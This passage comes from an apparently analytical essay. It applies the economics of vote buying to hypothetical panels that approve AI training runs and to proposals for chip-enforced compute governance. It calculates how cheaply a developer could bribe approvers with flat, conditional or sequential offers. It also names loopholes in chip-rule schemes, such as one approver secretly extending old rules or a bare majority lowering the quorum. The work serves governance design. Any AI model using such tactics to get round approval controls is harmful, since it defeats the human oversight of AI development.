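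Rasmusen and Ramseyer go further and argue that the bill worth 80 would pass for almost nothing, since the legislators know the lobbyist could afford to pay more. This holds only if the legislators still expect the bill to pass after seeing a tiny offer. If they took the offer as a cue to refuse, the lobbyist would have to raise it. Rasmusen and Ramseyer also think that legislators who can talk to one another would agree to turn down very small bribes, and that party leaders can keep legislators from rushing to vote for a bill nobody wants.

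### When losses are private

A cautious buyer can't rely on approvers to expect one another to sell their votes. Louis-Sidois and Musolff therefore ask what it costs to make a proposal pass in every equilibrium. When an offer allows several equilibria, they assume the committee settles on the one where the proposal is least likely to pass. They also assume that members don't know how much the others would lose.

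Their simplest committee has three members and needs two votes. Each member's loss is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1, and only that member knows it. If the buyer makes offers to just two members, each one's vote will decide the outcome if the other accepts. Either might have a loss close to 1, so the buyer has to offer each of them 1, for a total of 2.

If the buyer makes the same offer to all three, members with small losses sign first. Say that each signs if their loss is below some cutoff v. Because losses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, v is also the chance that any given member signs. A member is pivotal if exactly one of the other two signs, which has probability 2v(1 − v). For a member whose loss is exactly v, the expected cost of signing is

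v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v)

This member is indifferent when the offer equals that amount. An offer of 0.2, for example, can lead to three equilibria. In one, the cutoff is about 0.41 and the proposal passes 37 per cent of the time. In another, the cutoff is about 0.87 and it passes 95 per cent of the time. In the third, everyone signs. The buyer can't be sure which will occur.

The expression 2v²(1 − v) peaks at 8/27, about 0.296, when v is two-thirds. If the buyer offers each approver slightly more than that, no cutoff leaves anyone indifferent, and the only remaining equilibrium is the one where all three sign. The buyer then pays just over 8/9 in total, about 0.89, instead of 2.

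The members can't hold out together, because each can reason about how the others will vote. If the offer is 0.30, anyone whose loss is below 0.30 will sign even if certain to cast the deciding vote. All three can work this out, so each knows that the others have at least a 30 per cent chance of signing. Each must then put their own chance of casting the deciding vote at 70 per cent or less, so everyone with a loss below 0.30 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, will sign too. That makes casting the deciding vote even less likely, and the cutoff keeps rising until it includes everyone.

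At an offer of 0.30, this takes 17 rounds of reasoning, which is a lot to expect of a real committee. An offer of 0.35 takes five rounds and still costs the buyer only 1.05 in total, so a buyer who doubted that the members would reason through 17 rounds could pay a little more.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that, for a wide class of loss distributions, a buyer who offers everyone approached the same amount should pay for spare votes. To guarantee the result most cheaply, the number of members approached must be at least 1.5 times the required number of votes, minus one, or the whole committee if it is smaller than that. Under a five-of-nine rule, this means at least seven members. The more widely losses vary, the more members the buyer should approach, and when losses are spread evenly from zero upwards, approaching everyone is cheapest.

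### Nine members with unknown losses

Louis-Sidois and Musolff don't give a figure for nine members, but their cost formula makes it easy to calculate. If each approver's loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, five signatures are needed and the buyer makes the same offer to all nine, the formula is

10 × 9 × 70 × (5/9)⁵ × (4/9)⁴ ≈ 13

Each approver receives about 1.45. Buying only five votes would cost 50, because any of those five approvers might have a loss close to 10. The nine approvers lose 45 in total on average, so they are paid less than a third of what they lose by giving permission.

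A buyer who knew what each approver would lose could pay the five with the least at stake exactly that amount. This would cost 15 on average, slightly more than the flat offer. In this example, the buyer gains more from the approvers' doubts about whether their votes are pivotal than from knowing their losses. The flat offer also doesn't require a large reserve, because all nine approvers sign and the total is always 13.

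This price assumes equal offers. Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that unequal offers can't cost the briber less on a three-member committee when losses are spread evenly from zero, but they couldn't prove this for committees of every size. If unequal offers did cost less for nine members, the minimum price would be below 13.

Under the formula, the price also depends on the panel's size and the number of signatures required. Doubling the panel to 18 members and requiring ten signatures raises the cost only from 13 to 19, although the approvers' average total loss doubles from 45 to 90. With nine members, the cost rises to 31 if eight signatures are required and to 90 if all nine are. The last increase is so large because the buyer can no longer do without any vote. Each approver is pivotal if the others sign, so the buyer has to offer all of them the maximum.

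The price also changes if the buyer announces all the offers in advance and members then vote one at a time, each seeing the earlier votes. Early voters can take the money and rely on later voters to block the proposal. For nine members, the sure price is 18 when they vote in turn, compared with 13 when they vote at the same time. In a larger committee there are more people to rely on, and voting in turn becomes the cheaper case for the buyer. With 101 members and 51 votes required, buying the vote costs about 20 when members vote in turn and about 40 when they vote at the same time.

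The low prices depend on losses being hard to guess. Louis-Sidois and Musolff give the example of three members each known to lose 0.5. If they all behaved alike, the buyer could win by offering each slightly more than 0.25, for a total just over 0.75. But one can sign while the other two refuse, just as five approvers on the panel of nine can refuse together. To rule that out, the buyer has to pay two members 0.5 each, for a total of 1. By the same logic, if nine approvers are each known to lose 10, a flat offer that is certain to win their sign-off costs the full quorum loss of 50.

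The offers must also be public. Each approver accepts a small sum because they can see that the buyer has approached more people than necessary. If the buyer makes the offers privately, nobody can check this, and the buyer would save money by approaching only five. Approvers who realise this assume that their own signature will be decisive. Louis-Sidois and Musolff conclude that the buyer then has to pay the maximum loss for exactly the required number of votes, which puts the price for the panel of nine back at 50.

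## Offers made conditional on other votes, or made one by one

With a flat offer, five of the nine approvers can keep the price at 50 by refusing together, provided everyone knows what each of them would lose. A buyer can overcome this by promising far more for a signature that decides the outcome than for any other. Dal Bó showed that such a promise can win a vote for almost nothing. Approaching the approvers one at a time can have a similar effect.

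### Full payment only for a decisive vote

In Dal Bó's example, a developer wants to buy a green space from three neighbours at a very low price and cover it with houses. The sale needs two votes and would leave all three neighbours worse off. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the harm if that vote is decisive.

On the panel of nine, a buyer could promise 0.01 for any signature and a further 10 for a pivotal one. Each approver then faces these results:

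| Other approvers who sign | Result of signing | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.01 | 0 |
| exactly 4 | 10.01 − 10 = 0.01 | 0 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.01 − 10 | −10 |

Signing leaves the approver 0.01 better off in every row, so it is the best choice whatever the others do. Economists call such a choice dominant. All nine therefore sign, four more than the rule requires. No single refusal would have stopped the run, so nobody's signature is pivotal. The buyer pays 0.09 in total, and the approvers lose 90.

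Newman's low prices depend on each miner having little chance of deciding the result. That chance doesn't matter here, because the briber promises to cover the approver's loss whenever the signature is decisive. The offer therefore works as well on three members as on nine thousand, and it works on two if either one's signature is enough.

The buyer can make these offers privately, since no approver needs to know what the others will get. The buyer also doesn't need to know each approver's exact loss. If losses are private but can't exceed 10, a promise of slightly more than 10 for a pivotal signature is enough for every approver. With losses spread evenly from 0 to 10, the cheapest equal flat offer that is certain to succeed costs 13, while the conditional offer costs almost nothing.

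The result also hardly depends on what the run is worth to the buyer. A run worth 1 to the buyer would go ahead even though the approvers would lose 90 in total. The final count would not reveal the purchase either, because the buyer could make the offer to any six, seven or eight approvers and get exactly that many signatures. Six is the minimum because if only five signed, each signature would be pivotal.

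The method fails if the rule requires all nine signatures, because every signature is then pivotal and the buyer must fully compensate all nine approvers, for a total of 90. If the rule requires only eight, the buyer can still collect nine signatures, so no single one is pivotal and the price drops back to almost nothing. Raising the quorum therefore doesn't change the price of this kind of offer until every approver must sign.

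### Promises the buyer may never have to keep

The offer works only if the approvers believe the buyer will pay. By the time any large payment fell due, the buyer would already have permission for the run, and no court would enforce an illegal promise. Dal Bó assumes that buyers keep their word and suggests that a large corporation might do so to protect its reputation with future legislatures. A developer might have a similar motive if it expected to bring many training runs to the same panel, but would not if it needed permission only once.

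The buyer needs a larger reserve if approvers partly distrust the promise. Suppose they see a 20 per cent chance that the buyer would refuse to pay for a pivotal signature. A promise of 10 is then worth only 8 to them, so the buyer has to promise 12.5 and needs a reserve of 62.5. The buyer still expects to pay only the token sums. But if approvers find larger promises harder to believe, there may be no sum that persuades them.

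In a 2003 draft, Dal Bó considers members who ignore any set of promises that adds up to more than the decision is worth to the buyer. The buyer can avoid this by promising full compensation to only a bare majority. In the version of the panel whose members would lose 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18, making the conditional promise to all nine could cost the buyer as much as 70, because the five with the most to lose might be the only ones to sign.

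Instead, the buyer can make that promise to the five with the least to lose, and openly offer the other four a token sum for signing. The five sign because signing is their dominant strategy. The other four see that the run will go ahead anyway, so they sign for the token sum. Again nobody is pivotal and the buyer pays almost nothing, but the reserve is now only about 30, the quorum loss.

A buyer who can credibly afford the quorum loss therefore doesn't have to pay it. It also helps the buyer to seem rich or eager, whereas in ordinary bargaining buyers do better by hiding how much they want something.

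### What the buyer can see

To pay extra for pivotal signatures, the buyer has to know who signed and how many others did. The cryptographic signatures in some proposals for controlling AI chips could reveal both.

A buyer who could see only whether the panel gave permission would have to promise five approvers slightly more than 10 each, payable on approval. That comes to 50, the same as paying five approvers in full for their individual signatures. But the buyer would owe nothing if the vote failed, and so could pay out of the profits from the run.

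The buyer might also see only the number of signatures, not the names, so that payments can depend only on the count. Dal Bó finds that a committee of three can't be won for nothing this way. For a committee of five that needs three votes, he gives a scheme that comes closer. One chosen member gets a tiny payment if there are no yes votes or exactly two, and the other four each get a tiny payment if there is exactly one yes vote. Whenever there are fewer than three yes votes, some member can gain by switching, so no combination of definite votes that rejects the proposal is stable. But the scheme can fail if members choose at random, and everyone has to know all the offers and think them through.

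*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) finds a much smaller saving when members' losses are private. In a committee of seven that needs four votes, with losses between 0 and 1, payments that vary with the vote count lower the price from 4 to 3.86. In that example, hiding who cast each vote therefore removes most of the buyer's advantage, even if the count is public.

### Approvers who mind selling

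If each approver has the personal cost of 9 from the earlier example, the buyer must pay slightly more than 9 for an ordinary signature and 19 for a pivotal one. Six signers are enough that none is pivotal, so the total price is about 54. In Dal Bó's formula for larger committees, the buyer pays all nine members, for a total of 81, but three of those payments are unnecessary.

The conditional offer is still much cheaper than the 95 for an outright purchase. Its price would exceed the total-loss bound of 90 only if personal costs were above 15 each, compared with 8 for an outright purchase. The reserve doesn't fall, however, because if one of the six backed out, the other five would all be pivotal and the buyer would owe them 95.

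### Three members approached in turn

Chen and Zápal (2019), in *Sequential Vote Buying*, study a buyer who makes each member a single offer, one member at a time. Everyone sees the earlier offers and answers, and a member who accepts has to vote yes. Payment doesn't depend on how anyone else votes, so the buyer can't use Dal Bó's kind of promise, but the order of the offers can have much the same effect.

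Suppose a run needs signatures from two of three members. If it is approved, each member loses 10 and the buyer gains 25. The buyer pays members as soon as they accept. What the first member will accept depends on what would happen after a refusal. The buyer would then need both remaining members, and either could stop the run, so each would want 10. The buyer would pay the 20 because the run is worth 25.

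By refusing, the first member would therefore only delay the run, so they accept a tiny payment to sign. The buyer then needs one more signature from the two remaining members. If the second member refused, the buyer would pay the third member 10, so the second also accepts a tiny payment, and the buyer gets both signatures for almost nothing.

Now suppose the run is worth only 15 to the buyer. If the first member refused, the buyer would give up, because the other two would cost 20. The first member can therefore insist on 10. The buyer can't recover that payment, and approval is still worth 15, so if the second member refused, the buyer would pay the third 10. Knowing this, the second member accepts almost nothing, and the total is about 10.

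The outcome changes if the buyer promises payment that is due only once a vote takes place. After promising 10 to the first member, the buyer would gain only 5 more from approval, so wouldn't pay the third member 10. The second member can then insist on 10 as well. Two signatures would cost 20 for a run worth 15, so the buyer doesn't try to buy them.

Paying up front helps the buyer by making the threat to carry on believable. But carrying out the threat would take a reserve of 20, which is more than the run is worth. If the second member refused, the buyer would be 5 worse off than if they had never begun.

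### Nine approvers approached in turn

Chen and Zápal's conditions can also be worked out for the panel of nine, with five signatures needed and a loss of 10 each. These are the approximate prices:

| Buyer's gain | Three members, paid up front | Nine members, paid up front | Three members, promised payment | Nine members, promised payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | no approval | no approval | no approval | no approval |
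| 10 to 20 | 10 | 10 | no approval | no approval |
| 20 to 50 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | no approval |
| Above 50 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If the buyer pays up front, nine approvers are no harder to win over than three. A buyer who gains 15 from the run pays the first approver 10 and then needs four signatures from the remaining eight. If the next approver refused, the buyer would need four from seven, which is again a bare majority, and could get them by paying one of the seven 10. Since a refusal wouldn't stop the run, the next approver signs for almost nothing, and so do those who follow. The buyer pays about 10 in total for a run that costs the nine approvers 90.

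If losses differ, the strongest opponent may be among the cheapest to buy. Chen and Zápal give the example of four members who would lose 1, 4, 9 and 16, with three votes needed and a buyer who would gain 9.5. After paying the first two members 1 and 4, the buyer needs one more vote and could afford to pay 9 for the third member's. The fourth member therefore can't stop the proposal by refusing, and accepts almost nothing despite facing a loss of 16. The buyer can't get the third member's vote for almost nothing, because if that member refused, the only vote left would cost 16, more than the buyer would gain.

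These prices depend on the timing of the offers. Chen and Zápal find that if the buyer had to make every offer at once and the members then answered in turn, the price would be the full quorum loss, which is 20 for the three members and 50 for the panel.

Secrecy can also help a buyer who pays up front. A buyer with a gain between 10 and 20 has to pay the first member 10 only because the others would see a refusal and expect the plan to fail. If members can't see earlier answers, that outcome no longer holds, and there is an equilibrium in which the buyer pays almost nothing to anyone. When the buyer made flat offers all at once, secrecy instead raised the price.

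The calculation also assumes that everyone knows the buyer's gain and every member's loss. An approver who thought the buyer was about to give up would hold out for the full 10. An approver who took an illegal payment up front might keep it and refuse to sign, a possibility the model excludes.

*Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1994; published in *Public Choice* as *Cheap Bribes and the Corruption Ban*) also includes a version in which legislators vote in turn. Rasmusen and Ramseyer argue that the bill worth 14 to the lobbyist, which might fail if all the offers came at once, would pass without the lobbyist paying anything if the lobbyist approached the five legislators one by one. By their calculation, the lobbyist only has to be able to pay 5 each for half the required votes, or 7.5 in total.

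But as in the version with simultaneous votes, 5 is too little for a legislator whose vote makes the bill pass. With losses of 10, the same bill still passes, but Chen and Zápal's method gives a price of about 10 instead of zero.

### Contracts that keep out a rival

Rasmusen and Ramseyer adapted their model from a 1991 model of exclusive contracts that they co-wrote with Wiley. In the earlier model, an established firm pays its customers to promise not to buy from a new rival. Suppose there are nine customers, and the rival can cover its costs only if at least five are free to buy from it. The firm needs five signatures to keep the rival out, and if it gets them, all nine customers miss out on lower prices. A customer who expects five others to sign gains nothing by refusing, and may sign for very little.

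The customers are in the same trap as the panel facing a flat offer, and they can escape it the same way. If enough of them expect one another to refuse, the rival can enter. Segal and Whinston extended this work in 2000. Dal Bó cites them as showing that a firm can use contracts that each depend only on what that customer does to keep a rival out profitably, even when doing so is inefficient.

Segal and Whinston also let the firm return to customers who had turned it down. According to Chen and Zápal, this lets customers hold out for a better offer, but it also makes them compete with one another, because the firm can go back to any of them. In Segal and Whinston's model the competition matters more and the firm benefits, while a 2006 model by Genicot and Ray gives the opposite result. So it isn't clear whether a buyer who could return to approvers who had refused would pay more or less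 than the table suggests.

### Agreements to refuse

A pact among five approvers can defeat a flat offer, but not Dal Bó's conditional one. An approver who breaks the pact gains 0.01 even if theirs is the fifth signature, because the buyer then pays for the approver's whole loss.

A binding agreement among the members can make their votes more expensive to buy. Suppose that before any offers arrive, three members who would each lose 10 agree that everyone who votes no will receive 10 from each of the other two. If all three vote no, the payments cancel out. A member who switches from no to yes gives up 10 from each colleague, and so is 20 worse off however the others vote. This acts like a personal cost of 20 and raises the buyer's price from almost nothing to 60, twice what the three would lose together.

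For the panel of nine, a fine of 15 on each signer would raise the price of a conditional offer to 90. The members would need enough money to pay the fines and some way to enforce them. Dal Bó suggests that political parties partly serve this purpose, since they can reward and punish their own members. For an approval panel, a general fine on signing would also discourage approvers from permitting safe runs, so the agreement would have to cover only runs that all of them opposed.

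Dal Bó also considers members who can respond to an offer by voting to require unanimity. The ballot on this rule is secret, so the buyer can't pay for votes directly, but can still offer payments that give some members a reason to block the change. The cost depends on how many votes the change needs. On the panel of nine, if all nine had to agree to the change, the buyer could block it and get the run approved for about 10, by fully compensating one approver. If five votes were enough, Dal Bó's method would cost the buyer about 50. If any one approver could insist on unanimity, the price would be the full 90.

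Louis-Sidois and Musolff assume that members can coordinate on the outcome they like best but can't punish anyone who deviates from it. As their example of a three-member committee showed, this coordination doesn't stop someone from buying the vote cheaply when losses are private.

### Jimmy Hoffa's jurors

Louis-Sidois and Musolff illustrate their theory with Jimmy Hoffa, an American union leader who avoided conviction in a 1962 trial and later went to prison for jury tampering. Their account relies on testimony from Ed Partin, a former associate. Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as possible through several middlemen. The case involved at least several million dollars, but for one juror, Hoffa's promise to support a promotion was a sufficient bribe. Hoffa seemed to care little about secrecy and kept making offers after a juror had reported one.

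Louis-Sidois and Musolff think Hoffa wanted jurors to believe he had already bought the jury, so that each would think their own vote didn't matter. The many offers, small rewards and lack of secrecy match their model of a buyer who publicly pays for more votes than necessary.

However, there are simpler explanations. A federal jury must be unanimous to convict, so one juror can prevent a conviction. This resembles a one-of-twelve quorum rule, under which a defendant might approach several jurors in case most refused. The jurors may also have had little to lose from Hoffa going free, in which case a bribe had to cover only the risk and guilt of taking it. The model leaves out the danger of making many offers openly, because each additional person approached is another possible witness, and one juror did report an offer.

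## What happens when someone bids against the buyer

The prices so far are for cases where only one person is making offers. But a developer's training run may threaten a competitor's business or a government's security, and the competitor or government might pay approvers to refuse. The buyer then has to pay enough to stop someone else from buying the signatures back.

### Spare signatures as protection

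*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models two sides that each make one round of offers to legislators. The buyer, who wants a bill to pass, goes first. A rival who wants it to fail sees those offers and responds with its own, and each legislator takes the better deal. In the simplest version, legislators have no preferences of their own and sell to whoever pays more.

Let W be what blocking the run is worth to the rival, which is also the most the rival will spend. If the buyer has paid for m signatures and the rule requires k, the rival must win back m − k + 1 of them to leave the buyer one short. The rival will go after the cheapest ones, so the buyer gains nothing by paying some approvers more than others. With equal payments, the buyer is safe once any m − k + 1 of them add up to W. The total cost is then

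mW / (m − k + 1)

The table below shows the costs for the panel of nine with a five-signature rule and W = 20. The last column adds the personal cost of 9 from the earlier example.

| Signatures bought | Rival must win back | Payment for each | Total | Total with personal cost of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20 | 100 | 145 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 60 | 114 |
| 7 | 3 | 6.7 | 47 | 110 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 40 | 112 |
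| 9 | 5 | 4 | 36 | 117 |

A buyer with only five signatures needs all of them, so winning back any one must cost the rival the full 20. If the buyer adds a sixth, the rival must win back two, and the buyer can halve all the payments. Each further signature lowers the payment per approver again, and without personal costs the saving always exceeds the price of the extra approver.

Personal costs make buying extra approvers less attractive, because the buyer has to cover these costs for everyone who signs. Groseclose and Snyder's full model includes them by allowing legislators to dislike voting for a bill whether or not it passes. On the panel of nine, buying everyone is cheapest if the personal cost is below 4, and buying a bare majority is cheapest if it is above 40. In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, Banks (2000) derived general conditions for both extremes and found an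 error in the original condition for bare majorities. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) accepted the correction in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* and added an assumption to repair their result.

A lone buyer pays for spare votes to make approvers doubt that they are pivotal. In Groseclose and Snyder's model, the buyer pays for them so that a rival has to spread its budget over more approvers. These spare votes would save the buyer money even if each approver knew only about their own offers, provided the rival could see what the buyer had paid. If the rival had nothing to spend (W = 0), only the first reason for buying spare votes would remain.

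### Approvers who would lose from the run

The total of 36 applies to approvers who don't care about the run, but the nine on this panel would each lose 10. If the approvers can agree on which five will refuse, a flat offer has to cover that loss as well as the rival's bid. The buyer's cheapest option is then to pay seven approvers 16.7 each, or about 117 in total, so with a rival an approval can cost more than the total-loss bound of 90.

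With Dal Bó's conditional promise, the price again doesn't depend on the approvers' losses. Suppose the buyer offers each of the nine approvers 4 for signing and a further 10 if that signature is pivotal. Signing then leaves an approver 4 better off than refusing without pay from the rival, whatever the others do. To block the run, the rival would have to pay five approvers more than 4 each, for a total above the 20 that blocking is worth to it. All nine sign and the buyer pays 36, but the buyer must have 70 available in case only five sign.

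### Who gets the last word

The rival in this model has an advantage because it moves last. It can concentrate its money on five approvers, while the buyer has to protect all nine. A rival with 20 to spend can therefore deter any buyer for whom the run is worth less than 36, without spending anything.

*Sequential legislative lobbying* (Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets, 2012) studies this ratio for all kinds of voting rules. It uses the term "hurdle factor" for what the first bidder must spend per unit of the rival's value when voters have no preferences. The factor is 1.5 when two of three voters must agree, and the formula above gives 1.8 for five of nine. Under simple majority, it approaches 2 as the panel grows but never reaches it. A stricter quorum raises the factor much more. With nine approvers, it is 3 if seven must sign and 9 if all of them must.

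If the developer had the last word instead, the opponents would have to protect refusals, which under the five-of-nine rule would take 1.8 times what the run was worth to the developer. So it matters a great deal whether a signature is final. If a run can start as soon as the fifth signature arrives, opponents who learn of the purchase afterwards cannot respond. They get the last word only if approvers can withdraw their signatures during a waiting period.

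Grossman and Helpman objected in a 2001 book that nothing stops both sides from approaching legislators at the same time. Groseclose and Snyder's defence, as Fehrler and Schneider report in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (2019), is that supporters of a change have to build a coalition while defenders of the status quo can wait and respond. They also point out that some coalitions must hold together over several sessions, which gives opponents time to counterattack. Refusal is also the default on an approval panel, but a one-off signature gives opponents less time than a law that needs repeated votes.

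When both sides bid at the same time, neither can tailor its offers to the other's. In one three-voter example from Fehrler and Schneider, the buyer's expected offers fall from 5 to 2.25, and the buyer still wins at least 96 per cent of the time. With more voters, such games are too hard to solve in general.

Fehrler and Schneider also tested the model on students in Zurich, who played the two bidders while a computer voted for whoever offered the better deal. When the seven simulated voters were almost neutral and blocking was worth 12 to the rival, the buyer's best plan was to bribe all seven for a total of 25. The students who moved first bribed 5.6 voters on average and offered 69. They were right to bribe more voters than a majority required, but they offered far too much.

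In another version, the voters were strongly opposed and blocking was worth 60 to the rival. The buyer could guarantee a win worth 300 by spending 238, but about a third of buyers offered nothing, and buyers won only 49 per cent of the time. A rival may therefore deter some buyers who could afford to win. Rivals also bid irrationally at times. In 36 per cent of the cases where they won against the prediction, they had bid more than winning was worth to them. The experiment tests only the bidders, since its voters had no beliefs about one another and nothing to fear from taking a bribe.

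### When both sides can keep bidding

*Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) models two sides that take turns making offers for as long as they like. Neither side can lower an earlier offer, and the bidding ends when each has made an offer without changing who would win. This removes the advantage of moving last. How much voters receive depends mainly on when the payments are due.

Suppose first that a bidder must pay for every vote it collects, even if it loses. Dekel and colleagues find that the side with more to gain then wins and pays almost nothing, provided the two sides' gains differ by more than a few of the smallest possible payments. Say approval is worth 100 to the developer, blocking is worth 20 to the rival, and the smallest payment is 0.01. The developer offers 0.01 for each signature. The rival could offer 0.02, but it knows the developer would go higher. The rival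 would then lose and still have to pay the four approvers whose votes the developer didn't need, so it doesn't bid. The developer buys five signatures for a total of 0.05.

Neither the rival nor the approvers' losses affect the price here. Dekel and colleagues assume that voters sell to the higher bidder without considering whether their own vote will decide the result. They defend this for large elections, where random votes make a tie unlikely, but concede that a bare majority might stick with the lower bidder if each member knew their vote was decisive. That is much more plausible on a panel of nine, so 0.05 is probably too low.

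The result also depends on the weaker side knowing that it is weaker. A small doubt about the other side's resources does not necessarily change the outcome, but in a related auction Dekel and colleagues found an equilibrium in which both sides bid seriously and the sellers received substantial sums on average.

Payments that depend on the outcome lead to a real bidding contest. A developer might promise to build a data centre in an approver's country if the run goes ahead, and a rival might promise something else if it doesn't. The losing side never has to keep its promises, so it has no reason to stop bidding until it reaches its limit. The winner must beat that limit and also make up for the approvers' own preferences.

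On the panel of nine, the developer needs 50 to compensate five approvers who would each lose 10, and must also match the rival's 20. If approval is worth more than about 70 to the developer, it wins and pays the approvers about 70 in total. If approval is worth only 60, the rival wins and pays the approvers about 10 to vote as they would have voted unpaid. In general, the money goes to voters near the median, whose votes would be cheapest for the losing side to buy, while strong supporters and opponents get nothing.

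Approvers' reluctance also matters when both sides can keep bidding. An earlier draft of *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2004) considers legislators who care how they vote regardless of the result. When the bidders pay in advance, every 2 dollars' worth of reluctance to vote for one side hurts that side about as much as having 1 dollar less in its budget. If each of the nine approvers had 2 dollars' worth of reluctance to vote for the developer, 18 dollars in total, the developer would need a budget about 9 dollars larger than its rival's to win.

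### Who would pay for a refusal

A competing developer may have the strongest motive to bid against the buyer, and the money to do it. But its W is the business it would lose to the new model, which may have little to do with how dangerous the run is. It would bid to block a safe run by a strong competitor and ignore a dangerous run by a weak one. It may also need the same panel to approve its own runs, and two developers who expect to oppose each other repeatedly would save money by agreeing not to bid against each other.

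Governments have larger budgets and some reason to count the harm to their citizens. A government with authority over the developer can prohibit the run, so it has little need to bid. A government without that authority might have to bid against the developer's home government, which may want the run to go ahead.

An insurer's stake is limited to the claims it would have to pay. If a run could do 10,000 in damage but policies covered only 200 of it, blocking the run would be worth at most 200 to the insurers. A disaster large enough to bankrupt them would leave some claims unpaid, so any damage beyond that point wouldn't increase what they would pay to block the run.

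The people who would be harmed have the most at stake in total. Suppose the loss of 10,000 is in millions of dollars and is split equally among a million people, so that each would lose 10,000 dollars. If approval is worth 500 million dollars to the developer and the opponents bid last, a fund of about 278 million dollars is enough to deter the developer. Each person would put in about 278 dollars and get it back, because the fund never has to spend it.

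But each of them faces the same problem as a small miner or an approver. One contribution hardly changes the size of the fund, and anyone who contributes nothing gets the same protection. People also have to learn about the run before the vote and find someone they trust to hold the money. In their 2004 draft, Dekel and colleagues find that vote buying can produce the best outcome for voters overall if the bidders' budgets come from voters' donations and reflect what voters stand to gain or lose. If most people leave the donating to others, the budgets won't reflect those stakes. A tax could solve the problem, but only a government could collect it.

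### Protection or a market in signatures

The case for counter-bidding is that a credible rival can raise the price of approval without spending anything. Rivals also have a reason to watch the panel, and a rival that can't outbid the developer can still report it. Approvers might demand less to refuse than to sign, if they feel less guilty taking money for a decision they believe is right.

But if opponents will pay for refusals, approvers have a reason to invite offers from developers. In the example where approval was worth 60, the approvers collected 10 from the rival only because the developer was bidding too. An approver who would never have signed could pretend to be undecided and get paid to refuse. Payments for refusals may also be illegal, and a panel whose members take money from both sides can't easily treat bribery as disgraceful.

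Suppose that each approver has a personal cost of 9, leaving aside any losses from the run. A buyer without a rival then needs 45 for five signatures, and a rival with 20 to spend and the last word raises this to about 110. If bidding became so normal that the personal cost fell to 2, the buyer would need 54, still more than 45. The rival would make approval cheaper only if the personal cost fell below 1. The protection would be more fragile if both sides could keep bidding with payments in advance. By the rough rule in the 2004 draft, a fall from 9 to about 5 would then cancel it.

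There is little evidence on how quickly competition would erode the stigma. Dekel and colleagues assume there is no stigma to begin with. They cite a 1990 study by Anderson and Tollison, who claim that vote buying was widespread in Britain and the United States before the secret ballot and that the sums were small. The low prices could mean that voters saw little shame in selling, but they could also mean that voters doubted one vote would change the result.

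## Who would sign off on compute and training runs under current proposals

The nine-member panel with a five-signature rule is only an illustration. Most published proposals for controlling AI compute call for unanimity on at least some decisions, and several use different voting rules for different decisions. Depending on the proposal, a signature may change the rules that AI chips enforce, keep existing hardware running, or allow a particular training run to start.

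Under a k-of-n rule, n − k + 1 refusals block permission. With nine approvers, that is five refusals if five must sign, three if seven must sign, and one if all nine must sign.

### Rules that chips enforce

Aarne and Petrie give the most detailed voting rules. They propose chips that enforce agreed rules. A chip might, for example, refuse to train a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. A small group of major states or blocs would sign the rules, not individual training runs. Smaller states could form a bloc to share a signature.

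In the basic scheme, every approver must sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and a chip without valid rules locks down. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current ones. Without this option, any one approver could shut down the world's AI chips by refusing to sign.

Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a single approver extend the rules, but point out a loophole. If all the approvers agreed on stricter rules after learning of a new danger, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using those in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed.

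On a panel of nine who would each lose 10, a buyer seeking a run that the new rules forbid would then need one signature instead of nine, and the price would fall from 90 to 10. If an extension needed five signatures, the quorum loss would be 50. Aarne and Petrie suggest two other remedies. Chips could prove which rules they were running, although a state might claim to have lost the chips it was hiding. Alternatively, each approver's signing key could sit inside a device that cannot sign two conflicting sets of rules, but they say this idea needs more research.

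Aarne and Petrie's main alternative to unanimity is a k-of-n vote on rule changes. States could have different numbers of votes, and a large company might negotiate a vote for itself. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist this, because the others could outvote them and, for example, slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses. A state needs n − k + 1 votes for a veto, not n − k as they write. If a change needs five of nine votes, a state with four can't stop the other five from passing it.

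Each chip could also require its own operating licence. In one version, a licence from any one of several major states would be enough, so no state could switch off another's chips unless all the others agreed. This is a one-of-n rule, the easiest kind for a buyer to satisfy. If nine states would lose 2, 4, 6, up to 18, the quorum loss is 2. The developer's home government may also want the run to go ahead and sign without a bribe. A licence would only keep the chip working, so any other rules the chip enforced would still apply.

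The voting rule itself may be open to change. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the same kind of chip, the researcher David Dalrymple (known as Davidad) calls for "a quorum to change the quorum". The system could then start with one or a few countries and add more later without new chips. Dalrymple also wants the rules to be quick to update, perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an emergency.

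Davidad doesn't say how many signatures a change to the quorum should need, but that number could matter more than the quorum itself. If seven of nine approvers must sign a permission but any five can lower that requirement, five can change the rule and then give permission themselves, which reduces the quorum loss from 70 to 50. They could also lower the requirement to one signature, which would make later permissions even cheaper to buy.

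Davidad also wants to allow updates that permanently rule out certain future policies, which would partly solve this problem. The approvers could use one to set a permanent minimum quorum. But a buyer who controlled enough votes just once could also use one to permanently rule out a future restriction.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a simpler control. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, each with its own usage allowance. A licence tops up the allowance, every operation uses some of it, and the circuit stops when none is left. Petrie does not specify who would issue the licences, but mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement as possibilities.

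Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the signing keys, so that someone who stole one key couldn't issue licences. This may not protect against bribery. If five officials in one agency each held a key but all followed the same director's instructions, a buyer would need to bribe only the director.

### Three signatures every week

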